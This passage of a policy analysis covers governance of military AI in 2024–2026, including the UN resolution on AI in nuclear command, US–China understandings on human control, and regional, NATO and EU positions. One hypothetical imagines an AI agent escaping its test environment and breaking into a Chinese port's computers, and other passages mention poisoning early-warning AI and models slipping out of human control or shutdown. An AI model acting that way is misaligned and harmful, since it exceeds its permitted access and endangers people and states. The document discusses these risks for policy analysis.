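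Russia has made the same complaint about work within the UN. In 2024 it objected that the Dutch and South Korean UN resolution would fragment existing work such as the CCW talks. Russia can block decisions in those talks, so it has an obvious interest in calling other forums a distraction. No UN body was dealing with military AI as a whole until 2024, so the first summit filled a gap and took little away from the UN.

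The complaint has become stronger since then, because the General Assembly now covers the same subject, decides by majority and opened its June meeting to companies and researchers. The original reasons for working outside the UN therefore no longer distinguish REAIM very clearly. Its remaining advantage is that officers and engineers can compare methods informally, without negotiating a UN text. This suits the working groups and expert network that governments have so far declined to fund.

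Competition for diplomats' time may also increase. Before the A Coruña summit, Just Security predicted that if the CCW failed to agree a full negotiating mandate, pressure would grow for a treaty on autonomous weapons through the General Assembly. Governments would then be unlikely to accept a second formal process on military AI, and REAIM might have to give way. In November 2026, the CCW did not agree a full mandate. The A Coruña summit had already ended without indicating whether a fourth would be held in 2027.

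## Human control of nuclear weapons and the US–China understandings

The REAIM text from A Coruña dropped its predecessor's call for human control of nuclear weapons, but governments have pursued the subject elsewhere. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that people keep control of the systems that command nuclear forces, though six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, according to the US Treasury secretary, they agreed that AI should not start major military actions of any kind without human involvement. None of these commitments is legally binding.

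### How AI could enter nuclear command

A nuclear-armed state relies on sensors, command posts and communication links to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its forces. Specialists call this network nuclear command, control and communications. AI could be used in it to warn of attacks, advise leaders or launch weapons, and each use carries a different danger.

AI could sort through data from missile early-warning satellites and radars faster than people can, but it could also raise a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. An AI system would also be handicapped by its training data, which would have to come from simulations and missile tests because nobody has ever launched a large nuclear attack. An enemy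 might also feed the system corrupted data. According to the Arms Control Association, many experts, including former military officials, fear that such "poisoning" could lead to a hasty or misguided launch.

Decision-support software could estimate what an enemy is about to do and rank possible responses for a president or general. It could do harm without making an obvious mistake, because a leader with ten minutes to decide might consider only the options on the screen, or accept an assessment because there is no time to question it. Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think, but it could also lead everyone to expect a faster decision.

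The most extreme use of AI in nuclear forces would be to let it order a launch, since nobody could then correct its mistake. Few leaders would want to give up that decision, but a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has some reason to automate retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership, although people reportedly still had to take the final step.

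A rule that a person must decide on every launch would prevent only this last danger. The rule would still allow a president to fire missiles because of a false warning. The value of each commitment therefore depends on whether it also covers the warnings and advice that lead to the launch decision.

### The 2025 General Assembly resolution

Mexico began consultations on a resolution in July 2025. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta joined it in submitting the draft, according to the UN's record of the draft resolution (2025). The General Assembly adopted the text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control and communications systems* (2025), on 1 December as resolution 80/23.

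In the resolution, the Assembly "demands" that people maintain control and oversight of these systems, including any that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. "Demands" is stronger than the "encourages" and "calls upon" in the resolution on autonomous weapons, but it has no more legal force. The Assembly also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which their systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to voluntarily tell other governments how they apply those policies. Mexico stressed that the text would cost nothing and create no new process, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

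The dangers listed in the resolution mostly arise before a launch. They include shorter response times, intrusion into the systems, biased training data and "hallucinations", meaning false outputs that an AI system presents as fact. The demand for control therefore covers more than the launch itself, but the Assembly did not explain what control requires. It could mean that an officer must compare every AI warning with the original radar data, or only that someone must supervise the software.

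The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI each received more than 160 votes in favor the same day. The UN lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that all nuclear weapons states voted no or abstained, so China, which is not among the listed opponents, abstained.

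Some countries that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection also withheld support (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*), but Australia, which relies on American protection, told the First Committee that it would vote in favour.

### Why states with similar policies voted no

The resolution's preamble takes note of a British and French policy of keeping people in control of nuclear decisions, and of the 2024 affirmation by China and the United States. Three of these four governments then voted against the resolution. Their joint statement, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), gives only one reason, which is that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The statement then repeats their commitment to human control.

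The complaint about benefits has some basis. The resolution mentions ways AI might help to verify and carry out disarmament, but not that it might make early warning more accurate. But Australia also wanted more on the opportunities and still supported the text, as the three governments could have done.

Judging by the two wordings, they probably had other reasons too. Their own policy requires human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. This covers warnings and advice as well as the launch, but each government can judge which actions are critical. A government might decide, for instance, that software can route messages between command posts without supervision. The resolution instead covers the command systems as a whole. It also asks governments to publish how they keep control, which nuclear-armed states normally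 keep secret so that an enemy cannot exploit the details.

The resolution's sponsors and opening text may also have counted against it. All six original sponsors belong to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which France, Britain and the United States reject, and the text opens by calling the elimination of these weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. The American delegation was impatient with disarmament diplomacy in general. The United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) says the obstacle is the failure of China and Russia to engage in meaningful arms control, not a shortage of conferences and joint statements.

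Russia gave different reasons. Its delegate called the resolution premature because governments have no shared definition of AI or of human control, so countries could interpret any commitment differently. Russia also wanted nuclear-armed states to hold such discussions mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability, a balance in which no side gains by striking first.

Russia is right that the resolution leaves its main terms undefined. Governments can still make a useful promise before they agree on definitions, particularly about the clearest case, a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. Russia could have supported a narrower text limited to that case, but its statement did not propose one.

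The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026 but did not oblige the sponsors to submit another text, and it is unclear whether they did. Another route might have been the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament and the other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. But its 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, 2026), so it produced no agreed language on AI.

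The 75 parties to the ban treaty did agree on a text. On 4 December 2026 they warned that AI in nuclear command and early warning could increase the risks, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. They were more explicit than the Assembly had been, because they mentioned early warning. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026).

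*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as one of the resolution's main limits. The voting supports this view, because the governments that would have to change their command systems did not back the resolution.

### Biden and Xi on nuclear use

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the REAIM Blueprint, mainly because of a sentence calling for human control over all actions critical to decisions about nuclear weapons. The Lima statement is narrower and covers only the decision to use them.

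Under the Lima wording, either country could use AI to detect missiles or recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. This difference may explain why China accepted one text and not the other. China may also have found it easier to make a statement with the United States alone than to endorse a document drafted by American allies.

Biden had only two months left in office, but the commitment outlasted his presidency. The Trump administration dropped much of Biden's diplomacy on military AI, yet in October 2025 it joined Britain and France in reaffirming the wider policy, which also covers the actions that inform a decision to use nuclear weapons. Human control over nuclear use seems easier to accept than other limits, probably because no president wants to lose the power to decide. For the same reason, neither leader had to concede much in the Lima statement.

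### The AI dialogue of September 2026

Before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, members of Congress and AI industry leaders urged Trump to use the summit to pursue a safety framework. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, held preparatory talks with his Chinese counterpart in New York that week. He said they had discussed a regular "U.S.-China AI Dialogue" and that Washington had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). The Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have 'responsibility to ensure AI development under human control'* reports that China's commerce ministry said Chinese trade officials had begun discussing AI with the Americans. After the summit, the United States announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

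Trump had ruled out limits in advance. On the day of the talks he wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. He also wanted the two militaries to keep up regular dialogue and improve their communication in crises, according to NDTV Profit's *'Always Under Human Control'*.

An incident channel could be useful even without limits on AI. Suppose an AI agent run by an American company escapes its test environment and breaks into a Chinese port's computers. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government, perhaps in preparation for a blockade. A quick call from Washington could prevent retaliation, but only if the caller had access to the facts and the Chinese officials believed the call. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los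 Angeles Times that the value of a hotline would depend on who staffed it and how much each government prioritised it.

Bessent's description also left open which events would require a call. Governments might readily report a runaway civilian program but hesitate to admit a military malfunction, which would expose a weakness. Yet military malfunctions are the incidents an opponent is most likely to mistake for an attack.

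### What the two sides said about Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. Bessent made the most specific claim about military AI in a television interview the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, covers the interview. Trump's remarks appear in *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), a report for the Epoch Times. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations on right course* (2026) carries the account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. In the American quotations, "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

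| Source of the account | What it contains on AI | Military decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent, 20 November | Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"; AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" | Covered |
| Trump, after the trip | The leaders agreed on "joint guardrails" and would work together on "moderate regulations for safety purposes" | Not mentioned in the reported remarks |
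| China's account | Xi said the countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control" | Not mentioned |
| Written statements | No report of a text containing the agreement that Bessent described | None reported |

The Reuters report in The Straits Times and Frudd do not mention a written text of that agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which presents both the American and Chinese accounts, does not mention one either. The Epoch Times asked the White House for more detail but had not received an answer by publication.

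Unlike Bessent's account, China's refers to human control of AI in general and presents it as something Xi said the countries should do, not something the presidents had agreed to. China did report a joint pledge to cooperate more on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but that could cover many kinds of cooperation.

None of this shows that Bessent was wrong. The principle he described fits China's public position, since its delegate at A Coruña had said that weapons should always remain under human control. But if China later denied having accepted a limit on military action, or either side defined the limit narrowly, there might be no agreed text to consult. With the Lima statement, both governments had affirmed the same words, though it was short too.

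### Major military actions and machine-made target lists

Bessent described the understanding in several ways that differ in what they would cover. A rule requiring human involvement in "any military decisions" made by AI might apply to a warship gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles because the crew cannot react in time. A rule about "major military actions" would probably not cover that gun. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which covers only the start of an operation. Under that version, a president could order a campaign and let machines choose targets for the next month.

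Bessent did not define "major" in the reported remarks. The word could refer to the number of weapons, the expected deaths or the risk of a wider war, and an action can be major by one of these measures and minor by another. If one country's naval drone sank the other's patrol boat near Taiwan without anyone ordering it, the attack would involve only a single drone and a small boat, but it might start a war. The government that owned the drone would want to call the attack minor, and the other would not.

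The requirement for human involvement is just as loose. Suppose software searches satellite images and intercepted messages overnight and lists 600 targets for the first day of an air campaign. A general approves the whole list in half an hour, or three seconds per target, which is too little time to check whether a building is a clinic. The operation would still meet the standard as Bessent described it, because a human was involved before the launch.

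If the general's staff spent a week comparing each target with independent intelligence and removed 80 of them, the operation would also meet the standard, but no better than the first. Humanitarian law distinguishes between the two operations because it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. The CCW experts' report of September 2026 also calls for human judgment, which is more than involvement. In such cases, the Shenzhen understanding therefore adds nothing to armed forces' existing rules. To add something, it would have to specify what the person approving an attack needs to know and how much time they must have to refuse.

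The Shenzhen promise rules out any large operation that a machine starts entirely by itself. This would include a nuclear launch, so in that respect Shenzhen extends the Lima principle to conventional war. Few commanders would want to hand that decision to a machine today. The promise might matter more in future if one side came to believe that waiting for a person would make it lose the war, but it would also be harder to keep then. Each government would have to trust that the other had not automated first, with no means of checking.

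The understanding does not require either country to build fewer weapons. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead in AI. On 30 September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The command could grow to any size without breaching the understanding. American law might provide a stronger guarantee. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgement as the armed forces adopt AI, but Congress had passed neither by the Shenzhen meeting.

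### Whether two-power understandings displace wider ones

The Lima statement helped the wider effort in at least one respect, because the sponsors of resolution 80/23 quoted it and urged other governments to make similar declarations. Australia welcomed this support for existing commitments. An understanding between the United States and China can also be reached much faster than an agreement among the CCW's 128 members, and it involves the two governments whose competition worries others most.

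The US–China understanding also leaves out seven nuclear-armed states. Britain and France have declared their own policies, but the resolution records no such declaration by Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Russia's arsenal is comparable in size to the American one, and an automated Russian system could start a nuclear war regardless of what the United States and China had promised each other. Talks among nuclear-armed states, which Russia prefers, might address this problem better than a two-power deal or a General Assembly vote, but they would exclude the countries that would suffer from a nuclear war without having any say in starting it.

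The US–China understanding cannot have caused the United States to oppose binding rules at the CCW conference in Geneva, because the United States had resisted such rules for years before Shenzhen. The timing alone could suggest that bilateral deals displace wider ones. On 20 November Bessent was presenting human involvement in military decisions as a major achievement, and by the next morning the conference had ended without a commitment to the binding rules the United States had opposed, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots' as 128 States delay rules to 2028* (2026) reports.

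It would be easier to establish that bilateral understandings displace wider agreements if a government cited one as its reason for rejecting a wider text. The United States did not make that argument in its explanations of the 2025 vote. Its explanations show that it accepts human control of nuclear weapons as its own policy, even though it voted against the General Assembly's demand for it. Bilateral statements let the United States express the principle without having to report to anyone.

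Other governments could still use a written version of the Shenzhen understanding, as they did with the Lima statement. They could quote it in the 2027 CCW talks and ask both countries to explain what "major" means. Trump and Xi could provide a text when they meet at the G20 summit in Florida. Until they do, other governments have little to cite beyond Bessent's description, which does not appear in China's account of the meeting.

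## Positions taken by regional bodies and alliances

Governments in Latin America, the Caribbean and West Africa have issued joint declarations calling for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. NATO has written standards for its members' own use of military AI while urging them to adopt it quickly. The European Union has done some of both. The regions most united behind a treaty contain none of the leading developers, so they can limit what they buy and host but not what the United States, China and Russia build.

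### The Belén, CARICOM and Freetown texts

In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted the first regional conference of governments on autonomous weapons. In the resulting Belén Communiqué, states agreed to work together for a treaty containing both prohibitions and regulations. Stop Killer Robots' *Significant act of political leadership as 33 Latin American and Caribbean States* (2023) reports that 33 states supported the communiqué. Thirteen others, including the United States and Russia, attended the conference as observers.

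The conference took place a week after the first REAIM summit, where the United States presented its Political Declaration. Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, by two Human Rights Watch staff members, argues that the Dutch and American texts accept continued development of autonomous weapons as long as states follow existing law. The governments that endorsed the Belén communiqué wanted new law. They referred to "other multilateral fora" besides the CCW, but did not choose one for writing it.

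Caribbean and West African governments followed with texts of their own.

| | Belén Communiqué | CARICOM Declaration | Freetown Communiqué |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 24 February 2023 | 6 September 2023 | 18 April 2024 |
| States | 33 | Members of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), which spoke for 14 states at the UN a month later | Members of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), which then had 15; no list of those attending |
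| Wording on a treaty | "the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument" | "urgent pursuit of an international legally binding instrument" | "the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument" |
| Particular concerns | Dehumanisation of war, accountability | Gangs, terrorist groups, policing and borders | Arms trafficking, armed groups, a regional arms race |

These figures count some countries more than once. Latin America and the Caribbean have only 33 independent states, so nearly all of CARICOM's members must also have supported the Belén text. Together, the three texts represent at most 48 countries.

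CARICOM's members were the most specific about what a treaty should contain. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023), they wanted to ban unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons that can use force without meaningful human control. They also wanted to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people, as the ICRC had already proposed, and to regulate other autonomous weapons.

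CARICOM (2023) explains that earlier discussions focused on war, while Caribbean governments were also worried about domestic security, including weapons being diverted to criminals. A treaty that covered only armed conflict might do little about a gang that bought autonomous drones to attack police stations, or about police who used such drones against the gang.

These governments also had a practical reason to work outside the CCW in Geneva. Michael Jones, the head of CARICOM's security agency, said only four Caribbean member states belonged to the CCW, according to CaribMagPlus. The declaration encourages work in the UN General Assembly, where the states without a CCW vote have one. In *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty*, Article 36 likewise values the Belén text partly because it brought these states into the discussion.

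West African governments meeting in Freetown blamed poorly regulated arms trafficking for worsening the region's conflicts, according to ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024). They connected this problem to autonomous weapons, which they feared would become easy to copy and trade, and whose spread they feared would bring "the risks of arms race and of conflict escalation". Neighbouring states could start such a race by buying the weapons from abroad, even if none of them could develop the technology.

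The Freetown governments cited both earlier regional texts and promised to work towards a common regional position. Belén had therefore given other regions a model, but it is harder to show that the declarations changed what governments did in the CCW. Bruun and colleagues record that in May 2023 nine Latin American countries joined Nigeria, Sierra Leone and three others in proposing a draft protocol on autonomous weapons. The proposal came less than three months after Belén, but some of the sponsors had wanted a treaty for years.

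A later joint statement showed that support was uneven. Brazil delivered it in September 2025 for 42 CCW members that were ready to negotiate an instrument. Twelve were Latin American, but only two, Nigeria and Sierra Leone, belonged to ECOWAS. The statement did not specify a binding treaty, so it was less demanding than the Freetown text. Argentina, which had sponsored the 2023 draft but changed government that December, did not join the statement and later abstained on the General Assembly's 2025 resolution. Regional declarations of this kind do not bind the governments that sign them or the governments that follow.

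### The African Union's unfinished common position

African bodies had backed human control before the Freetown conference. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called for meaningful human control over autonomy in weapons, and the African states at the CCW experts' talks asked for a binding instrument. The African Union's Peace and Security Council, which deals with conflicts on the continent, held its first meeting on AI in June 2024.

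The African Union's *Communiqué* (2024) instructs the special rapporteur on international law and cyberspace to prepare a common African position on how humanitarian law governs AI in armed conflict. It also asks the AU Commission, the organisation's executive, to develop frameworks for overseeing the use of AI in military operations, and requests a broader common position on AI, peace and democracy. Common positions can help small foreign ministries in negotiations by giving them shared legal work to rely on. The AU had adopted one on international law in cyberspace months earlier.

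Nearly two years later, the Council was still asking the Commission to speed up work on the broader position. The African Union's *Communiqué* (2026) from its April meeting does not mention the position on humanitarian law. The Council did support rules consistent with humanitarian law and "principles of meaningful human control", and expressed concern about the "potential weaponization of AI". But most of its decisions dealt with investment, data, African languages and the continent's ability to develop its own technology.

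In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Dersso and Habu (2026) welcome the April meeting as a move away from the Council's early enthusiasm for AI. They want the Council to pay more attention to autonomous weapons, algorithmic targeting and drone warfare, because drones have become preferred weapons in several African conflicts. They also warn that different parts of the AU are making AI policy separately and may contradict one another.

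The African states' joint position at the UN has also been cautious. In a statement to the First Committee, the African Group (2025) said that human control and accountability must remain central to every military use of new technologies. It asked for a legally binding instrument to prevent an arms race in outer space, but did not repeat its 2021 request for one on autonomous weapons. It may still want one, because it associated itself with a statement by the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries that has supported such a treaty.

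### NATO's principles and its push for speed

NATO's 32 members include the United States, so its standards apply to the country with the largest military AI programme. In 2021 the allies adopted their first AI strategy, with six Principles of Responsible Use:

- **Lawfulness:** armed forces develop and use AI in line with national and international law, including humanitarian law and, "as applicable", human rights law.
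- **Responsibility and accountability:** they use appropriate judgement and care, and a person remains clearly responsible.
- **Explainability and traceability:** people can understand a system's output and reconstruct how it was produced.
- **Reliability:** the system works dependably for defined uses.
- **Governability:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.
- **Bias mitigation:** developers and users try to reduce unintended bias.

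NATO calls its AI principles a baseline and a commitment covering AI that allies "develop and consider for deployment". The commitment is political, and some allies already had their own national principles.

The United States accepted provisions in NATO's 2021 principles that it has resisted elsewhere. In 2025 it rejected references to human rights law in the UN resolution on military AI. In the CCW talks it has disputed whether humanitarian law requires explainability and traceability, but NATO's members could adopt both as good practice without settling that question. As allies, they are also less likely to suspect one another of using a technical standard to hold them back. The American position has since changed with the administration, so the 2021 principles may not reliably indicate what Washington would accept now.

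Common standards for testing and documentation help allied armies decide whether to rely on each other's software. If an Estonian artillery unit receives a list of targets from British software, its commander needs to know how the British tested the software, in what conditions it fails and who checked the list. The commander can find this out quickly if both armies test and document their systems in similar ways. Otherwise, the unit must either trust the list blindly or ignore it.

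NATO allies set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022 to help put the principles into practice. NATO (2022) describes the board as a forum for allies and the focal point for the alliance's work on responsible AI. Each government still decides which weapons to buy, and the board cannot stop one from fielding a poorly tested system.

NATO gave speed more weight when it revised the strategy in July 2024. In its announcement, NATO (2024) said the aim was to accelerate the use of AI in a safe and responsible way. The priorities included applying the six principles, making allies' systems work together and cooperating more closely with industry and universities. In the strategy, NATO called it "vital" to use technologies such as generative AI "as soon as possible", where applicable. NATO says its plan for autonomous systems also seeks public trust in how the alliance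 uses them and "clear pathways" for introducing them in line with the principles.

NATO treats responsible use as a way to adopt AI faster, because armed forces with agreed procedures can approve new systems with less argument. This approach could reduce the risk that governments in an arms race cut corners on testing. However, it does not slow the competition and might speed it up, since Russian planners can read that NATO intends to move quickly but cannot check whether its members follow their own safeguards.

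### The European Union's ban, fund and industrial strategy

In September 2018 the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for international negotiations on a treaty to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that select and attack individual targets without meaningful human control. The resolution did not bind the member states, which control their own armed forces and decide EU foreign and defence policy mostly by unanimity.

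Since then, the EU has put more effort into military AI. The European Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, which promotes AI in industry and public services, includes defence among its priority sectors. The strategy is compatible with the Parliament's position, because a government can support a ban on weapons without human control and still buy AI for maintenance, intelligence or supervised drones. But it makes the definition of human control more important, since that definition will determine how much of the new technology a ban would cover.

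The EU also has one binding rule in this area. The 2021 regulation that created the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development, bars the fund from financing lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over decisions to select and attack people. The fund can still pay for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures against such weapons.

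Companies that want money from the Fund have to comply with the rule, which gives it more force than a declaration. The rule also shows that governments can write "meaningful human control" into law, though the phrase remains controversial in Geneva. But it covers only projects that the Fund supports. A member state could pay for an excluded weapon from its national budget, or buy one from the United States or Israel.

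EU members disagree about going further. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven states that proposed treaty negotiations for the November 2026 CCW conference. Fifteen of the EU's 27 members joined Brazil's 2025 statement, which left open whether an instrument would be binding. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, joined, but Poland and the Baltic states did not. A common EU position has to accommodate both groups. The EU's AI Act excludes military uses, which leaves these decisions with national governments.

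### ASEAN, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has concentrated on cooperation between armed forces. In February 2025 its defence ministers issued a joint statement on cooperating on AI in defence. Such statements are not legally binding, and ASEAN decides by consensus, which makes it difficult to add firm limits.

Differences between the Philippines and Singapore show why ASEAN has difficulty reaching consensus. At the Costa Rica conference, the Philippines called for meaningful human control over every weapon system throughout its life, according to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs. It hosted its own regional conference later in 2023 and sponsored the draft CCW protocol that year. Singapore, which has one of the region's most advanced armed forces, warned in 2026 against a premature treaty. A consensus text can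 contain roughly what both could support, which is careful testing and exchanges of experience.

China, Russia and India belong to both BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a Eurasian security body, which gives the two bodies more influence over the main competitors. In July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro that gave the UN the central role and focused on development, access to technology and national sovereignty. The SCO has also treated AI largely as a matter of development and equal access.

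A limit on military AI agreed in either group would cover two of the three biggest military powers. But Russia, China and India disagree about new rules on autonomous weapons, so they could most easily agree on general principles and on opposition to Western control of the technology.

The SCO's history suggests a more practical possibility, a regional agreement on military transparency, which Russia and China have accepted before. In 1996, before the organisation existed, China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan agreed to exchange information about their forces near their shared borders and to limit and announce military exercises there. However, relations were improving at the time, and the measures covered troops and equipment that observers could see.

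### What a region could do on its own

Confidence-building measures may be the most useful thing regional bodies can offer. Guterres recommended them in his 2025 report and wanted regional groups to tailor them to the challenges of AI. For example, two neighbours that both send autonomous patrol boats into a disputed strait could tell each other when the boats would operate, agree on a distance the boats must keep from other vessels, and set up a telephone line between their naval commands. If a boat then came too close because of a navigation fault, the other navy would have a reason to call before shooting. Officials from 128 countries in Geneva could not easily settle such details for every border.

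A region could also prohibit certain weapons on its territory. Africa has done this for nuclear weapons through the Treaty of Pelindaba, which bans states from acquiring, testing or stationing nuclear explosives on the continent. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could take effect without Russian or American consent, and could bar its members from buying the weapons and foreign forces from keeping them at local bases.

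An African zone free of autonomous weapons would be much harder to enforce than the Treaty of Pelindaba, which bans nuclear weapons on the continent. Nuclear explosives need rare materials that international inspectors can track, whereas a software update might turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one. African armies already use drones in war and might want to keep the option of making them more autonomous. A narrower ban on weapons that target people, as CARICOM proposed, would restrict them less, but inspectors would still have to examine software to know what a drone could attack.

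Weapon-free zones also depend on countries outside them. The Treaty of Pelindaba, which makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, has a protocol in which nuclear-armed states promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. The United States has signed the protocol but not ratified it. A zone free of autonomous weapons would need a similar promise from the main military powers. Otherwise, its members would have given up weapons that others could still use against them.

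Regions that import weapons have some influence as customers. If ECOWAS members all demanded the same test results and the same limits on autonomous functions, a supplier that wanted to sell in West Africa would have a reason to meet those demands. A single small country would have less bargaining power. The AU's Peace and Security Council has already called for policies that support technology transfer and the disclosure of source code, though to help Africa catch up rather than to inspect weapons. Importers' influence is limited because manufacturers earn most of their money elsewhere, and the United States, China and Russia buy largely from their own industries.

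NATO includes the United States, where leading AI developers are based, but none of the alliance's main rivals. Its members can coordinate their own standards, but they learn nothing about China's or Russia's by doing so. Measures to reassure an opponent require both sides to take part. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe still includes both Russia and the NATO countries, but its military transparency arrangements barely function because of the war in Ukraine.

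## Civilian AI agreements that leave out the military

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual Dialogue on AI without a vote. Russia, China and the NATO countries, which have no regional body in common that could limit military AI, did not block the resolution, but it excludes military uses. The Council of Europe's AI treaty and the EU's AI Act, which have more legal force than almost anything governments have written about military AI, also exclude military uses. The declarations from a series of AI summits have not addressed competition between states.

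### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed that day, but the convention binds only those that ratify it. Those that do must make sure that AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). They must also address the risks from other private uses, but can choose how.

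One sentence in Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes defence: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The European Commission (2025) attributes the exclusion to the organisation's 1949 Statute, which puts national defence outside its work. Any treaty negotiated there would have had the same gap, without any government having to ask for it.

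The negotiating governments had a choice about national security, and they agreed that a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests. These activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption". That overlooks the conditions, but a government that uses the exemption does escape the convention's own requirements on transparency and oversight. SecurityWeek adds that when international tensions are high, a government can describe almost anything as national security.

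If a police force, an intelligence agency and an army all bought the same face-recognition software, the convention would cover the police. The government could exempt the intelligence agency when it was protecting national security, and the army's use for national defence would fall outside the convention altogether.

The convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with rights. It would therefore do little to slow even a purely civilian race to develop more capable AI.

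### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies directly in all 27 member states and allows large fines. Article 2 exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies whether the user is an army or a private contractor.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. Member governments then added exclusions for defence and national security. They argued on legal grounds that the EU treaties make national security each state's responsibility and leave defence policy largely to unanimous decisions. The Act's preamble also describes public international law as a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. In practice, this leaves the subject to bodies such as the CCW, where governments have not agreed on binding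 rules.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption for products with more than one use. If a company sells image-recognition software to both armies and border police, the police version has to meet the Act's requirements, but the army can use the same software without meeting them.

The exemption applies to AI systems, and the Act has separate duties for companies that market general-purpose models, the large models on which many different products run. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. According to Bruun and colleagues, it directs developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks by default:

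- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- offensive cyber operations;
- people losing the ability to control or shut down a model;
- harmful manipulation.

The first two are of military interest, so the Act affects some technology that armed forces buy. But its influence on the main rivals is uneven. By January 2026 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the Code, Meta had refused, and no Chinese company had endorsed it. The Commission had also proposed simplifying the Act and delaying parts of it.

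### How the UN's exclusion grew

The UN panel and Dialogue originated in the Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted in September 2024. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on how the two bodies would work, and the military exclusion became stricter over successive drafts. In a June 2025 version of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the words "non-military domain" only described the subject of the Compact. In the next draft, they limited the scope of the resolution. By the draft of 17 July, they also limited the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly adopted that version on 26 August.

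None of these drafts shows who asked for the changes. The facilitators wanted a text that nobody would vote against, which gave any worried government considerable influence. States with large military programmes had an obvious reason to keep 40 independent scientists away from those programmes. Governments that preferred to discuss weapons in Geneva may have wanted the same exclusion to avoid duplicating the work there.

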